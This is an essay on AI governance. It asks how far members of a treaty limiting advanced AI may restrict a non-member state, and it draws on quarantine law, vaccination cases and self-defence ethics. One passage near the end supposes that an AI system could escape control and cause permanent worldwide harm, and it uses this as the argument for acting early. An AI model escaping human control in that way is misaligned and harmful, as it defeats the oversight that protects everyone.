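# Quarantine of holdouts and the least restrictive means standard

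## What a holdout is and what quarantining one would mean

A holdout is a state or community that refuses to join an agreement limiting a dangerous technology. Members of the agreement quarantine a holdout by restricting what it can build, buy or exchange, while leaving it free to stay outside. The word "quarantine" comes from medicine, where health authorities restrict people who may be carrying a disease before knowing whether they are. The main limit on such measures also comes from public health ethics. Under the least restrictive means standard, an authority may restrict people only as much as its aim requires.

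A framework is an agreement or set of founding rules that limits dangerous technology and that its members enforce, possibly with the help of advanced AI. A holdout is a state, community or person that refuses to join a framework, and refusal alone is not a sign that the holdout is dangerous.

If the technology could do harm worldwide, a framework protects its members only as long as outsiders don't build it either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that a halt to developing AI far smarter than humans "must extend to all countries". They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the United States and China without global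 enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These estimates are rough and date from 2025, but the problem of outsiders catching up does not depend on the exact numbers.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 adds that the third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Members therefore cannot bind a holdout, but they can agree on their own conduct, including what they will sell to it and whom they will let in from it. Such a treaty can seriously affect a holdout even though it imposes duties only on members.

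### Four positions

"Non-party" is the neutral legal term for a state that has not joined a treaty or has left it. A holdout is a non-party that has rejected membership, rather than one that has delayed joining or is indifferent to it. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, "non-party" covers a range of cases.

Four states never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. The first three have nuclear weapons, while South Sudan has, as far as anyone knows, never tried to get them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NPT tutorial*. South Sudan would therefore have nothing to dismantle if it joined. The treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India, Israel and Pakistan would have to dismantle their arsenals to join,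 as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, which North Korea argued it had already served in 1993. There is still no definitive legal opinion on whether it remains a party, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A state that leaves, unlike one that never joined, may have had help as a member. The NPT supports the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology among its parties, and a departing state keeps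 what it has learned.

A state can also join an agreement and cheat. Libya belonged to the NPT when its leader, Muammar Qadhafi, admitted in December 2003 to having pursued a nuclear weapons programme in breach of the treaty. The United States and Britain dismantled the programme the following year under international oversight, as NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* recounts. Libya was not a holdout, because it had consented to the rules. Other members could therefore hold it to them, which they cannot do with a state that never consented. Scher and colleagues likewise list countries outside their agreement and secret projects by countries inside it as separate threats.

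Finally, a state can comply without joining. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal association of governments, not based on a treaty, that tries to stop the spread of missiles and drones. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists 35 members and four "unilateral adherents" that the members recognise as such: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. China and Israel have declared themselves adherents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. Israel therefore holds nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the rules of the missile regime, which it has not joined either. Whether a state is a holdout, and in what sense, depends on the framework in question.

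### Country H

Country H is an invented example. It has 5 million people and one data centre, with a capacity of 2,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The data centre supports the country's hospitals and a translation service. Country H has no programme for training AI models and has threatened nobody. It refuses to join an AI framework or to let the framework's inspectors in.

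Country H's 2,000 H100-equivalents are 125 times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster, which is 16 H100-equivalents. Country H is still far behind the leading developers. Its centre would draw only about three megawatts, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes leading developers building on the scale of a gigawatt, several hundred times more.

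The hardware is still dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for training, the whole centre performs 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Country H could exceed that limit within a month without buying anything, if it were willing to interrupt its hospitals' computing.

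Of the four positions, Country H fits that of the states that never joined. It may also be complying without joining, since nothing it does would break the framework's rules. But members cannot confirm this, because they would know that it has a building full of chips but could not inspect what happens inside.

### Quarantine, medical isolation and the cordon

The standard definitions of quarantine and isolation come from the International Health Regulations, the rules between states on the international spread of disease. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives their current wording. Quarantine restricts the activities of "suspect persons who are not ill", or separates them from others, to prevent possible spread. A suspect person is one whom a state considers exposed, or possibly exposed, and who could be a source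 of disease. Medical isolation separates people who are ill or contaminated from others. Because authorities quarantine people on suspicion rather than known illness, a quarantined person may turn out to be healthy.

Two details of the definition matter for holdouts. Restricting someone's activities counts as quarantine, even without separating them from others. Quarantine can also apply to baggage, containers and goods, so it is ordinary to use the word for a measure aimed at particular objects.

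According to Upshur's *The Ethics of Quarantine* (2003), quarantine is meant to break the chain of transmission and to let doctors find and treat people who fall ill. It usually lasts for the incubation period, the time between exposure and symptoms. It doesn't always require force. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, about 30,000 people in the Toronto area went into quarantine, and the city's health department reported issuing only 22 mandatory detention orders. Most exposed people agreed to stay home and gave civic duty as their main reason, according to *Pandemics*, a briefing from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. A holdout has already declined to cooperate in one respect, but it might still accept some limits.

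*Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* gives two reasons why quarantine is usually harder to justify than medical isolation. Quarantine confines people who might not be infected, and it often forces them to stay close to people who are, which raises their risk of infection. The first reason applies directly to Country H. The second applies more loosely, because a state that members cut off may have to deal mainly with other outsiders, some of them more dangerous than it is.

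A sanitary cordon closes off a whole area and everyone in it, whether or not they have been exposed. In 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, the Liberian authorities put one around West Point, a slum of 75,000 people in the capital, Monrovia. Moore (2020), in *Ebola, quarantine, and the need for a new ethical framework*, argues that this was not ethically justified. Some communities in the region resisted such closures. *Acceptability of community quarantine in contexts of communicable disease epidemics* reports that soldiers and armed police moved against one of these communities in Liberia, and that one boy died of gunshot wounds. Diplomats borrowed the term after the First World War for the belt of states France used to try to contain Germany and Soviet Russia. A cordon around Country H would cut off its farmers and schools along with its data centre.

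Technology-limited quarantine, at the narrow end, cuts a holdout off from specified dangerous technologies and leaves its other trade, travel and contact free. In an early case from October 1962, President Kennedy (1962) announced what he called a quarantine of offensive military equipment on its way to Cuba. American forces would turn back ships from any country that carried such weapons, but would not for the time being deny Cubans the necessities of life. Kennedy said the measure could be extended to other cargo.

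The Cuban case shows that a narrow restriction can still depend on armed force. It also fits the medical vocabulary badly. Country H is like a traveller who might have caught something, whereas Cuba was closer to a patient with a confirmed infection, because American aircraft had photographed the missile sites.

### From disease to technology

A state's capability corresponds to a person's exposure to disease. A person is suspect because they have been near the disease, and a state because it has chips, trained staff or designs that someone could use to make the dangerous thing. The analogy is weaker after that point, because an infection develops whether or not the patient wants it to, while 2,000 chips used for translating documents become dangerous only if someone decides to use them differently. Any forecast about Country H therefore depends partly on what its government will choose.

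Inspection takes the place of testing, and the health regulations already use the word for examining facilities, goods and records to see whether a risk exists. Inspectors in Country H's data centre could see whether its chips were serving existing models or training new ones. Without inspectors, members have to rely on what they can observe from outside, such as chip purchases and power consumption.

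For a holdout, the equivalent of the incubation period is the time needed to build. Arms control specialists use the term "breakout time" for the interval between a state's decision to break through a limit and its success, during which others can still respond. It varies greatly with what the state already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country starting afresh might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, while one with chips in place might move quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives construction times of about 4 months for the fastest completed expansion of a leading data centre and 12 months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale.

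*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a state that breaks out of an AI pause would need to catch up with the leader. In its main example, a state that breaks out at the start needs 12.0 months. If it has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months. The monitoring required to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to this interval, so it rises to about 2.7 times as much (12.0 divided by 4.4). The model describes parties to a pause, and a holdout of Country H's size would start from much further back. But the interval also shrinks as computing power grows, and if members have any margin in the model at the outset, that margin is smaller after 24 months.

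A disease's incubation period starts at exposure and runs out, so a medical quarantine ends by itself. Waiting also doesn't make a disease incubate faster. A building project can start on any day its owner chooses, so a year in which Country H trains nothing is only weak evidence about what it will do the next year.

### What members can restrict

Members could act on Country H's capabilities, its trade or its contacts. A limit on capabilities governs what the holdout may possess or do. For example, MIRI's *Summary* of its draft says that a state that leaves must give 12 months' notice, during which the remaining members may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. For Country H, the equivalent might be a ceiling on the number of chips it runs in one place. Capability limits are the most intrusive kind because they apply inside the holdout's territory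 and are hard to enforce without its cooperation or the use of force.

Trade limits control what crosses the border. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which participants would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced AI chips. Such a rule would not touch the 2,000 chips Country H already has, and would affect the country only when those chips wore out or it wanted more.

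Contact means the movement of people and ideas. One way to restrict it is a visa ban, which MIRI lists among the responses to a state that is credibly trying to build superintelligence. On the facts given, Country H is not trying to do that. Governments might use "visa ban" for a ban on Country H's AI engineers or for a ban on all its citizens, but the first would be far narrower.

Members can also use any of these limits to recruit outsiders. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country that signs and complies may buy advanced chips in quantity, so the rule that keeps chips from outsiders also gives them a reason to join. The question is how far members may go to protect themselves while Country H remains outside, without making its position so difficult that joining is no longer a choice.

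Two tests from law and ethics help to set that limit. They require different things, though Upshur treats them as a single principle. The least restrictive means test requires members to choose, among measures that achieve their aim equally well, the one that restricts people least. If refusing to sell Country H more chips would protect members as well as a full embargo would, they may not impose the embargo.

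Proportionality review tests, in order, whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a milder measure would do so equally well, and whether the gain is worth the burden. A chip ban could be the mildest measure that works and still fail the last test if the harm to Country H's hospitals outweighed the danger the ban removed.

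## Refusing to join and posing a danger are different grounds

Both tests presuppose that members have a reason to restrict Country H. Country H has refused to join and may be dangerous, but its refusal doesn't establish that it is dangerous. In medicine, the holdouts are people who refuse vaccination during an epidemic. Health officials have sometimes tried to quarantine them for refusing, and several courts have had to decide whether the officials could do so.

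### Brooklyn, 1894

Smallpox spread through Brooklyn, then a separate city from New York, in the winter and spring of 1894. Colgrove (2004) points out in *Between Persuasion and Compulsion* that New York State required vaccination for schoolchildren but never passed a law requiring it for adults. Brooklyn's health commissioner, Z. Taylor Emery, could impose quarantines, however, and his department used this power to get people vaccinated. His rules let vaccinators ask the police to shut in the residents of "infected houses" until everyone inside had accepted the vaccine. In practice, officials also shut in people in houses with no infection.

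One such family, the McCauleys, lived a block from a smallpox case. All three refused vaccination, and the next day two policemen stood at their doors. Officials forbade the family to leave and local grocers, butchers and bakers to deliver food. The McCauleys escaped to New Jersey through a hole in a closet wall, then came back three days later and agreed to vaccination. If they had been carrying smallpox, the quarantine would have led them to take it to another state.

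William H. Smith ran a delivery and hauling business from a stable in the same city. On 2 May 1894 the department's inspectors gave him and an employee, Thomas Cummings, 24 hours to get vaccinated. Both refused, and on the afternoon of 3 May a policeman told Smith he had to stay inside. On 4 May Emery proclaimed that anyone who refused vaccination should be quarantined at once and held "until he consents". The mayor and the president of the county medical society approved the proclamation in writing. Smith got out that afternoon, after about 25 hours, on a writ of habeas corpus, a court order to bring a detained person before a judge.

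Emery had a serious argument. More than fifty cases of smallpox had occurred within three miles of the stable, and Smith's drivers carried goods all over the city. Emery warned that people who handled bedding and furniture were especially likely to be exposed to the disease and spread it. A driver in the same trade had spread it during an outbreak in 1886, and at least one child had died.

The first judge ruled for Smith. In February 1895 an appeal court ruled for Emery, finding "neither coercion nor compulsion" because the men could end their quarantine by accepting the vaccine. Later that year the state's highest court reversed that decision in *Matter of Smith*. Judge Gray examined the two laws on which Emery relied. The city charter let the commissioner take the measures he believed in good faith were necessary during an epidemic. Gray held that this covered people infected or actually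 exposed, but gave no power to quarantine everyone who refused vaccination.

The state's public health law required the "isolation" of people "infected with or exposed to" a contagious disease. It used that one word for what are now called quarantine and medical isolation. Gray wrote that exposure meant "the actual fact and not a mere possibility". Emery had alleged only that Smith's business might involve carrying articles from infected places and that Smith might catch smallpox and pass it on, not that he had handled an infected article or been near a patient. The court upheld the release of both men, who were still unvaccinated.

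Gray was interpreting statutes and did not rule out that the legislature could authorise what Emery had done. He also allowed local officials "some latitude of a reasonable discretion" in an emergency. But refusal was not one of the conditions for quarantine, and the official had to show facts that met those conditions.

Smith also sued Emery for $10,000 in lost business and won $641.32. The judge excluded evidence about the number and location of smallpox cases and how the disease spreads, and refused to let a doctor give an opinion on whether Smith had been exposed. In *Smith v. Emery* (1896), an appeal court found that this was a mistake and ordered a new trial. Justice Bradley wrote that anyone can see that sharing a room with a patient is exposure, but in less obvious cases it "may be a question of medical science and skill". Emery had some evidence that Smith's men had been near infected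 houses and had met people who lived in them. A doctor might have been able to explain whether that amounted to exposure.

Bradley kept Gray's main requirement, so Emery would still have had no defence without actual exposure. A second judge, Willard Bartlett, agreed that Emery could prove the facts about contagion but doubted that experts should be allowed to tell a jury that a given series of events amounted to exposure. According to Colgrove, the litigation ended there, so no court settled whether Smith had been exposed. Officials could infer exposure from circumstances, with expert help, but they had to prove that the particular person they had confined had been exposed.

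### When refusal itself breaks a law

A legislature can make it an offence to refuse vaccination. Massachusetts let a town's board of health require vaccination when the board thought public health demanded it, and adults who refused had to pay $5. The Cambridge board required it in February 1902, when smallpox was increasing there. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5 and ordered him held until he paid. He could be convicted without proof that he had been near a smallpox patient, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two, as FindLaw recounts.

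Members of a framework might cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* as proof that refusal can be enough, but Jacobson was subject to the law he broke. Justice Harlan (1905) relied on a community's right to defend itself against an epidemic, and he stressed that the objectors were residents who enjoyed the protection of the local government. Country H is not a resident of the framework and has no duty under a treaty it never signed. Members could reply that Country H benefits from the framework anyway, because limits on dangerous AI make outsiders safer too. That is true, but Jacobson was also represented in the legislature and could have moved out of Cambridge, while Country H has no vote in the framework and cannot relocate.

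Harlan did mention quarantine, writing that an American who arrives on a ship that has had yellow fever or cholera aboard may be held, even if he seems healthy, until an inspection shows that the danger has passed. This traveller is held because of the voyage, whether or not he has refused anything. Colgrove reads the decision as also allowing states to quarantine people as a penalty for refusing, but the case before the Court involved only a fine.

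New York City used the Massachusetts approach during a 2019 measles outbreak. It ordered vaccination for children in the affected ZIP codes and threatened parents with fines of up to $1,000. A judge dismissed the parents' challenge, according to The Daily Beast's *Measles Crisis*.

Courts have also let communities withhold benefits from people who refuse vaccination. In 1894 the doctor who had helped Smith sued to get his own two unvaccinated children into a Brooklyn school. He lost because the judge considered schooling "a privilege rather than a right". Ten years later, in another case, New York's highest court upheld the same school vaccination requirement, which applied whether or not a child had been exposed to the disease.

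This matters for Country H because much of what members might do to it is refuse to sell. A member that won't export its own chips is acting more like the school than like the policeman at Smith's door. The comparison with the school is weaker if members also stop everyone else from selling to Country H, as Emery's officials stopped grocers from selling to the McCauleys. Members need a better reason than Country H's refusal to join if they are going to block its trade with third parties.

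### Rockland County, 2019

Measles cases began appearing in Rockland County, north of New York City, in October 2018. Officials first kept unvaccinated children out of schools that had cases, then out of nearby schools that had no cases but low vaccination rates. They raised the rate a school had to reach from 70% to 80% and finally to 95%. On 26 March 2019 the county executive, Ed Day, barred unvaccinated minors for 30 days from any place where more than ten people were meant to gather, including shops, places of worship, schools and buses. The order exempted infants under six months, children with proven immunity and children who could not be vaccinated for medical reasons. Violating it could bring a $500 fine or six months in jail, and a child could be freed from the ban early by getting vaccinated, according to JURIST's *New York judge blocks county ban on unvaccinated minors in public*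 (2019).

The county's attorney said that tracing had stopped working and told the radio station WNYC that families were not cooperating. WNYC's *Rockland County Measles Ban Goes Into Effect* (2019) reports that people known to have measles had gone to public places and that their parents refused to answer questions. Dorit Reiss (2019), a law professor, defended the ban as the last step in a long effort to control a large outbreak. The county had seen 158 cases by 2 April, 86% of them in minors. If officials can't find out who has been exposed, they may fall back on vaccination records, which are easy to check. But the resulting order was over-inclusive because it also confined children who had been nowhere near a case.

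The ban lasted nine days before Justice Thorsen (2019), in *W.D. v County of Rockland*, stopped the county from enforcing it. He noted that the children whose parents had sued attended schools with no reported cases and, by their parents' account, posed no immediate threat there. But he relied mainly on the emergency statute. He doubted that 166 cases in six months among roughly 330,000 people made an "epidemic", and the statute limited each order to five days. He did not rule that refusal can never be a ground for exclusion.

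The county's next order was much closer to what Gray had required in 1895. It covered anyone with measles, and anyone exposed to a patient "as evidenced by laboratory evidence or a measles tracing investigation", for up to 21 days. It applied regardless of why a person was unvaccinated, and also required people to tell officials about their illness and contacts, with fines of $2,000 a day. The county's press release appeared in the Rockland Times' *Health Commissioner Issues New Order re: Measles Outbreak* (2019). The change was partly tactical. WAMC's *Rockland Puts New Measles Order Into Effect* (2019) quotes an explanation that the emergency statute had little case law behind it, whereas courts had often upheld a health commissioner's powers.

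In *M.A. v. Rockland County Department of Health* (2022), a case about the first order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit sent the parents' claim of religious discrimination back for trial. One open question was whether the county had meant to stop measles or to encourage vaccination. The ban exempted children with medical reasons for not having the vaccine, although they could catch and spread measles as easily as the children of objectors. Judge Park wrote in a separate opinion that the county had conceded this. The exemption makes sense if the aim was to raise vaccination rates, since nobody can persuade a child to have a vaccine that would harm them, but it is harder to explain if the aim was to stop transmission.

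Members can apply the same comparison to their own conduct. Suppose another state has 2,000 H100-equivalents and no inspectors, but is still negotiating or was never invited to join. If members restrict only Country H and cannot show that it is more dangerous than the other state, they are restricting it for refusing to join.

### South Carolina, 2025–26

Between October 2025 and March 2026, South Carolina had the largest US measles outbreak in more than three decades, according to CIDRAP's *South Carolina measles outbreak ends as US cases near 1,800* (2026). Of the 997 known cases, 940 were in Spartanburg County, and at least 932 were in unvaccinated people. The state declared the outbreak over on 27 April, after 42 days (two incubation periods) without a new case.

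Officials asked exposed people who were not immune to stay at home for up to 21 days. They could avoid quarantine by having the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine within 72 hours of exposure, as the University of South Carolina told its students and staff. If they didn't, quarantine ended when the incubation period did. The reason someone was unvaccinated made no difference. Charleston County School District's *Measles Information for Families* lists students with religious and medical exemptions together among those the district might exclude after an exposure. Officials in West Texas had recommended a similar rule for schools in 2025, according to *Notes from the Field*, though it did not cover children who were homeschooled or went to unaccredited private schools.

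The first large quarantine covered 153 unvaccinated students at two schools. Only 21% of students at one school had all their required vaccinations, so the rule affected that school most, but only after measles had reached it. Investigators then reviewed more closely who had been exposed and let some students return, leaving 139 in quarantine, according to CBS News' *139 unvaccinated students quarantining after measles exposure at South Carolina schools*.

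The early results were encouraging. On 14 October the state announced five new cases, all students already in quarantine at home. They had exposed nobody else because they had gone home before they became infectious. An outbreak timeline by Healthbeat, a public health news outlet, lists three more cases on 17 October among people in quarantine. In late November, all seven cases in one update from the South Carolina Department of Public Health were in people already in quarantine.

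Over the Christmas holidays, investigators tracing contacts could not reach anyone at several schools to get the names of exposed students, and one private school refused to hand over its students' details until the state threatened enforcement and possible fines. By 9 January, there had been 99 new cases in three days. The South Carolina Department of Public Health (2026) had 200 people in quarantine by then, but its epidemiologist, Linda Bell, said hundreds more had probably been exposed without knowing it.

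The South Carolina Department of Public Health's *DPH Announces End to Measles Outbreak in Upstate at 997 Cases* (2026) gives the final count. Officials asked 874 students to quarantine and sent 2,294 quarantine letters. At least one school went through three rounds of quarantine. The outbreak cost the state an estimated $2.1 million, or about $2,100 per case, not counting families' lost wages and schooling. Officials also named a restaurant as an exposure site after getting the date of a patient's visit wrong, and its manager said business was down for two months.

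MMR vaccinations rose by 31.3% across the state compared with the year before, and by 93.6% in Spartanburg County, while refusers who had not been exposed could still go to school. The evidence that a narrow quarantine contains a danger or persuades people to get vaccinated is weak. The state had no comparison group, such as a similar county that kept only sick people at home, so nobody knows how many cases the quarantines prevented. The quarantines also covered only the people investigators had found. People they missed may have been exposed in different places and may have behaved differently.

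The timing of the vaccinations doesn't clearly show that quarantine caused them either. In the second half of October, while the first quarantined students were at home, the state's mobile clinics gave only 28 doses. Demand rose sharply in January, when cases did, and Spartanburg County gave 162% more measles vaccine than in the previous January. Fear of measles would explain this at least as well as a wish to avoid quarantine. Officials credited the end of the outbreak to cooperation with quarantine and medical isolation, to vaccination, and to the large number of people already infected, which would have slowed the disease under any policy.

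### Are the chips an exposure?

South Carolina officials asked students to stay home only if they were both exposed and susceptible. An unvaccinated student who had not been exposed could stay in class, as could an immune student who had sat next to a patient. Refusing the vaccine mattered because it left a student susceptible, but students who could not have the vaccine were susceptible too.

Country H would be susceptible if nothing reliable stopped its government from using its chips dangerously. Inspectors could provide that protection, and technical limits built into the chips might too. A state with the same hardware under good inspection would be like the immune student. Country H has refused the framework's inspectors and has not offered any others, so members can reasonably treat it as susceptible. It is harder to say whether owning 2,000 H100-equivalents amounts to exposure or only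 to the kind of possibility that the court rejected in Smith's case.

The argument for exposure starts from the fact that Country H already has enough chips installed to exceed the draft treaty's limit on training runs. Officials could hold Harlan's traveller because of where he had been, even though he seemed healthy and had done nothing wrong. Bradley's ruling also supports the argument, because it let experts say whether circumstances amounted to exposure when this was not obvious to others. A specialist in AI training might look at Country H's building, staff and power supply and conclude that the danger is already there.

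The argument that Country H poses only a possible danger compares its chips to Smith's wagons. Emery knew that Smith had drivers, that they crossed infected districts, and that such businesses had spread smallpox before. These facts showed that Smith had the means to spread the disease, but not that he had been exposed to it. Country H's chips are also a means, and the rest of the case against it is that the government may take the chips away from its hospitals, that it may train a model, and that the model may turn out to be dangerous. On the facts given, none of these has begun.

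Smith could not have made smallpox with his wagons, but an owner of enough chips can make a dangerous model if it also has the people and the methods. How close Country H is to exposure therefore depends on what it still lacks. If the methods are public and only hardware is scarce, owning enough hardware is close to exposure. If a dangerous model would take far more computing power than Country H has, or skills that nobody there has, its data centre is much more like Smith's stable.

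Country H seems closer to the stable, because it is far behind the leading developers and has no training programme. If it exceeded the draft treaty's limit, it would break a rule it never accepted, but that alone wouldn't show that it was building something that could threaten other countries. Members would need experts to show that a training run of that size, or a series of them, could create such a threat. The experts' answer could change even if Country H bought no more chips, because better methods let people do more with the same chips.

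The most serious reply is that waiting for proof may be fatal. Brooklyn recorded 459 smallpox cases and 102 deaths in 1894, but the city could recover, and an official who acted too late in one street could still act in the next. If a single AI system could escape control and do permanent worldwide harm, members would not get a second chance. They might also have no warning, since Country H could start training in a building that they cannot enter. The rule works for smallpox because a community survives its errors, so it may be the wrong rule for AI.

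This is a good argument for acting early, but a standard based on exposure already allows that. Officials in South Carolina didn't wait for students to fall ill. Members who followed the same approach could act on signs that Country H was preparing to train a dangerous model, before training began. When the harm is irreversible, it also makes sense to accept weaker evidence of those signs, such as one credible report instead of three, but members would still need evidence about Country H.

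If the mere possibility of danger were enough, there would be very little to look for. That possibility exists for every uninspected state with a similar data centre and, unlike a student's exposure to disease, it never expires. Members might still argue that the combined danger from all such states is too great to accept. They would then be relying on self-defence, or on a duty to accept a small burden to spare others a great harm, and could not claim that Country H had been exposed to anything.

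Smith's rule is also difficult to apply because it depends on officials being able to investigate. Gray wrote that officials could isolate people and things only after inspecting them and discovering that they had been exposed. Emery's inspectors could enter the stable and ask where the wagons had been, but the members' inspectors cannot enter Country H. If members must prove what is happening inside, Country H can make proof impossible by keeping inspectors out.

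Health officials have faced a milder version of this, and they treated withholding information as separate from refusing the vaccine. Rockland County's second order allowed fines for people who hid their contacts, and South Carolina threatened the private school with enforcement over its records. Neither government had to assume that whoever withheld the information was infected. Members have no such authority over Country H, but they can ask it for particular facts, such as its power records or a list of the jobs its chips run, without asking it to join.

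If Country H also refuses those requests, members may reasonably become more suspicious, but they should be careful about how much they infer, because the government might be protecting patients' records or military secrets. A presumption of dangerous intent, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, risks in effect making refusal a sufficient ground again. Members can get some evidence without a visit. If Country H ordered 20,000 more chips while its hospitals' needs stayed the same, or began hiring engineers who specialise in training large models, members would have the kind of facts that Emery failed to produce about Smith.

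## Why a holdout who has done no wrong might be restricted

Even if members found good evidence that Country H was dangerous, they would still have to justify restricting a country that has harmed nobody and broken no rule it accepted. Quarantine raises the same problem, because people exposed to a disease have usually done nothing wrong. Philosophers have defended quarantine as self-defence and as a small sacrifice that people owe to others. Two of them have extended this reasoning to dangerous criminals, which brings it closer to the case of a state that might choose to do harm.

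### Self-defence

Wilkinson (2007), in *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, starts from the premise that people may use force against a serious threat to their life or health, if the force is proportionate and nothing milder would stop the threat. Self-defence can justify more than an appeal to good results can. A surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to give organs to five dying patients, but someone under attack may kill the attacker to save a single life. If compulsion counts as self-defence, it only has to avert at least as much harm as it causes, whereas overriding the rights of a person who threatens nobody requires a much larger gain.

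One objection is that a contagious person may never infect anyone. Wilkinson replies that self-defence always involves some uncertainty, since an attacker's gun may misfire, and that a less likely harm justifies milder force. He gives no figure for the probability below which no force is justified.

The next premise is that a state, like a passer-by, may defend people under threat. One reason to be wary of this is that in 1927 the US Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* when it allowed the compulsory sterilisation of a woman in *Buck v. Bell*, and supporters of such policies said they were defending society's strength. Wilkinson answers that his argument covers only harm to individuals, such as catching tuberculosis, not harm to a society's strength or way of life. Members could therefore use his argument to protect their citizens from a dangerous AI system, but not to protect the framework's authority.

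The argument also depends on the claim that a blameless person can be a legitimate target. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined someone thrown down a well towards a person at the bottom, who can survive only by destroying the falling body with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks the person at the bottom may fire, because even a blameless threat can violate someone's rights. Jeff McMahan disagrees, because he thinks the falling person is no more responsible than a bystander. Wilkinson avoids taking sides by arguing that people who catch a disease through no fault of their own still become responsible for endangering others if officials credibly tell them about the danger and how to avoid it, and they refuse to do so.

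Whether Country H is responsible for the threat depends on what members have told it. If they showed it that training runs above a certain size endangered other countries, and it refused to stay below that size, it would be responsible. If they only told it to join, its refusal would be much weaker evidence of responsibility, because it could avoid endangering anyone without joining.

The last premise is that the person the state restricts really is a threat. Wilkinson thinks compulsory quarantine doesn't satisfy this premise, so the argument fails to justify it. Suppose officials quarantine 100 people for 14 days and 5 of them are infectious. Self-defence justifies restricting those 5. The other 95 are innocent bystanders, who play no causal part in the threat. They spend a total of 1,330 days in quarantine, out of 1,400 for the whole group. If each infectious person would have infected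 two others, the quarantine prevents ten infections, and harmless people lose 133 days for each one. That trade-off may be worthwhile when the disease is Ebola, but this doesn't make restricting the 95 an act of self-defence.

Officials who quarantine all 100 people deliberately confine every one of them, so they cannot rely on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee when it would be wrong to intend it. They could say that they intend to confine the infectious people and merely foresee confining the others, but this only picks a convenient description of what they do. If any true description could make a harm unintended, nobody would ever intend harm. Wilkinson points out that officials who quarantined him would be confining a man born in Aldershot without intending to confine someone born there.

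Someone who reasonably mistakes a harmless stranger for an attacker may be justified in using force. But officials who know that most of the 100 are healthy can't claim to have made such a mistake. Wilkinson compares this to a crowd of 100 in which 99 people helped to kill a policeman and one tried to save him. A court should not convict all 100 just for being in the crowd, even though each is 99% likely to be guilty.

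This comparison with criminal conviction is open to question. Conviction is a punishment, and it makes sense to demand more certainty for a prison sentence than for two weeks at home. It would also be odd if officials could confine people who were each 99% likely to be infectious one at a time, but not 100 of them at once. Neither point justifies the quarantine in the example, though, because nobody could reasonably believe that a person with a 5% chance of being infectious is infectious.

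Wilkinson allows that quarantine might be justified, either because it prevents enough harm to override people's rights or because people owe it to one another as a matter of fair play. But any justification must also apply to the 95.

### Easy rescue

*Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* offers one reason to restrict a holdout who has done no wrong. It builds on the philosopher Peter Singer's case of someone who walks past a pond where a child is drowning. The passer-by must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Few people would disagree, but it is less clear how much a rescuer must be willing to lose. Singer's answer is anything not of comparable moral importance, which could require people to give up their livelihoods to stop an epidemic. The paper rejects this as too demanding. It argues that people must act if the burden on them is small enough to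 be "reasonably bearable" and the benefit to others is large relative to that burden. The burden includes any foreseeable risk of serious disability or death.

The argument then needs the premise that staying in quarantine is an easy rescue. Nobody knows which 5 of the 100 people are infectious, so each of the 100 can spare others a 5% risk by staying at home. The duty therefore extends to the 95 healthy people whom the self-defence argument does not cover.

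Quarantine has often been far from easy. During the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic, many quarantined families in Liberia received no food supplies, and some had no access to water or sanitation. The paper accepts that the duty of easy rescue does not require people to submit to quarantine in such conditions. It gives Sella Kafta, a village of 1,000 people in Sierra Leone, as a better example. The authorities quarantined the village for three weeks after one woman died of Ebola. Soldiers and police enforced a curfew, but outside organisations brought food, water and solar-powered telephones, and helped with the farms so that crops would not rot. According to the paper, a state should reduce the burden of quarantine in this way if it can, and other countries should help if it can't.

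The paper's final premise is that a state may enforce duties that place little burden on each person and prevent great harm to others. This is more limited than the claim that a state may force people to do whatever they already ought to do, which is doubtful. People ought to visit their sick parents, for example, but the police should not make them. The limited claim is easier to accept for infectious disease, because someone who ignores the duty could kill a stranger.

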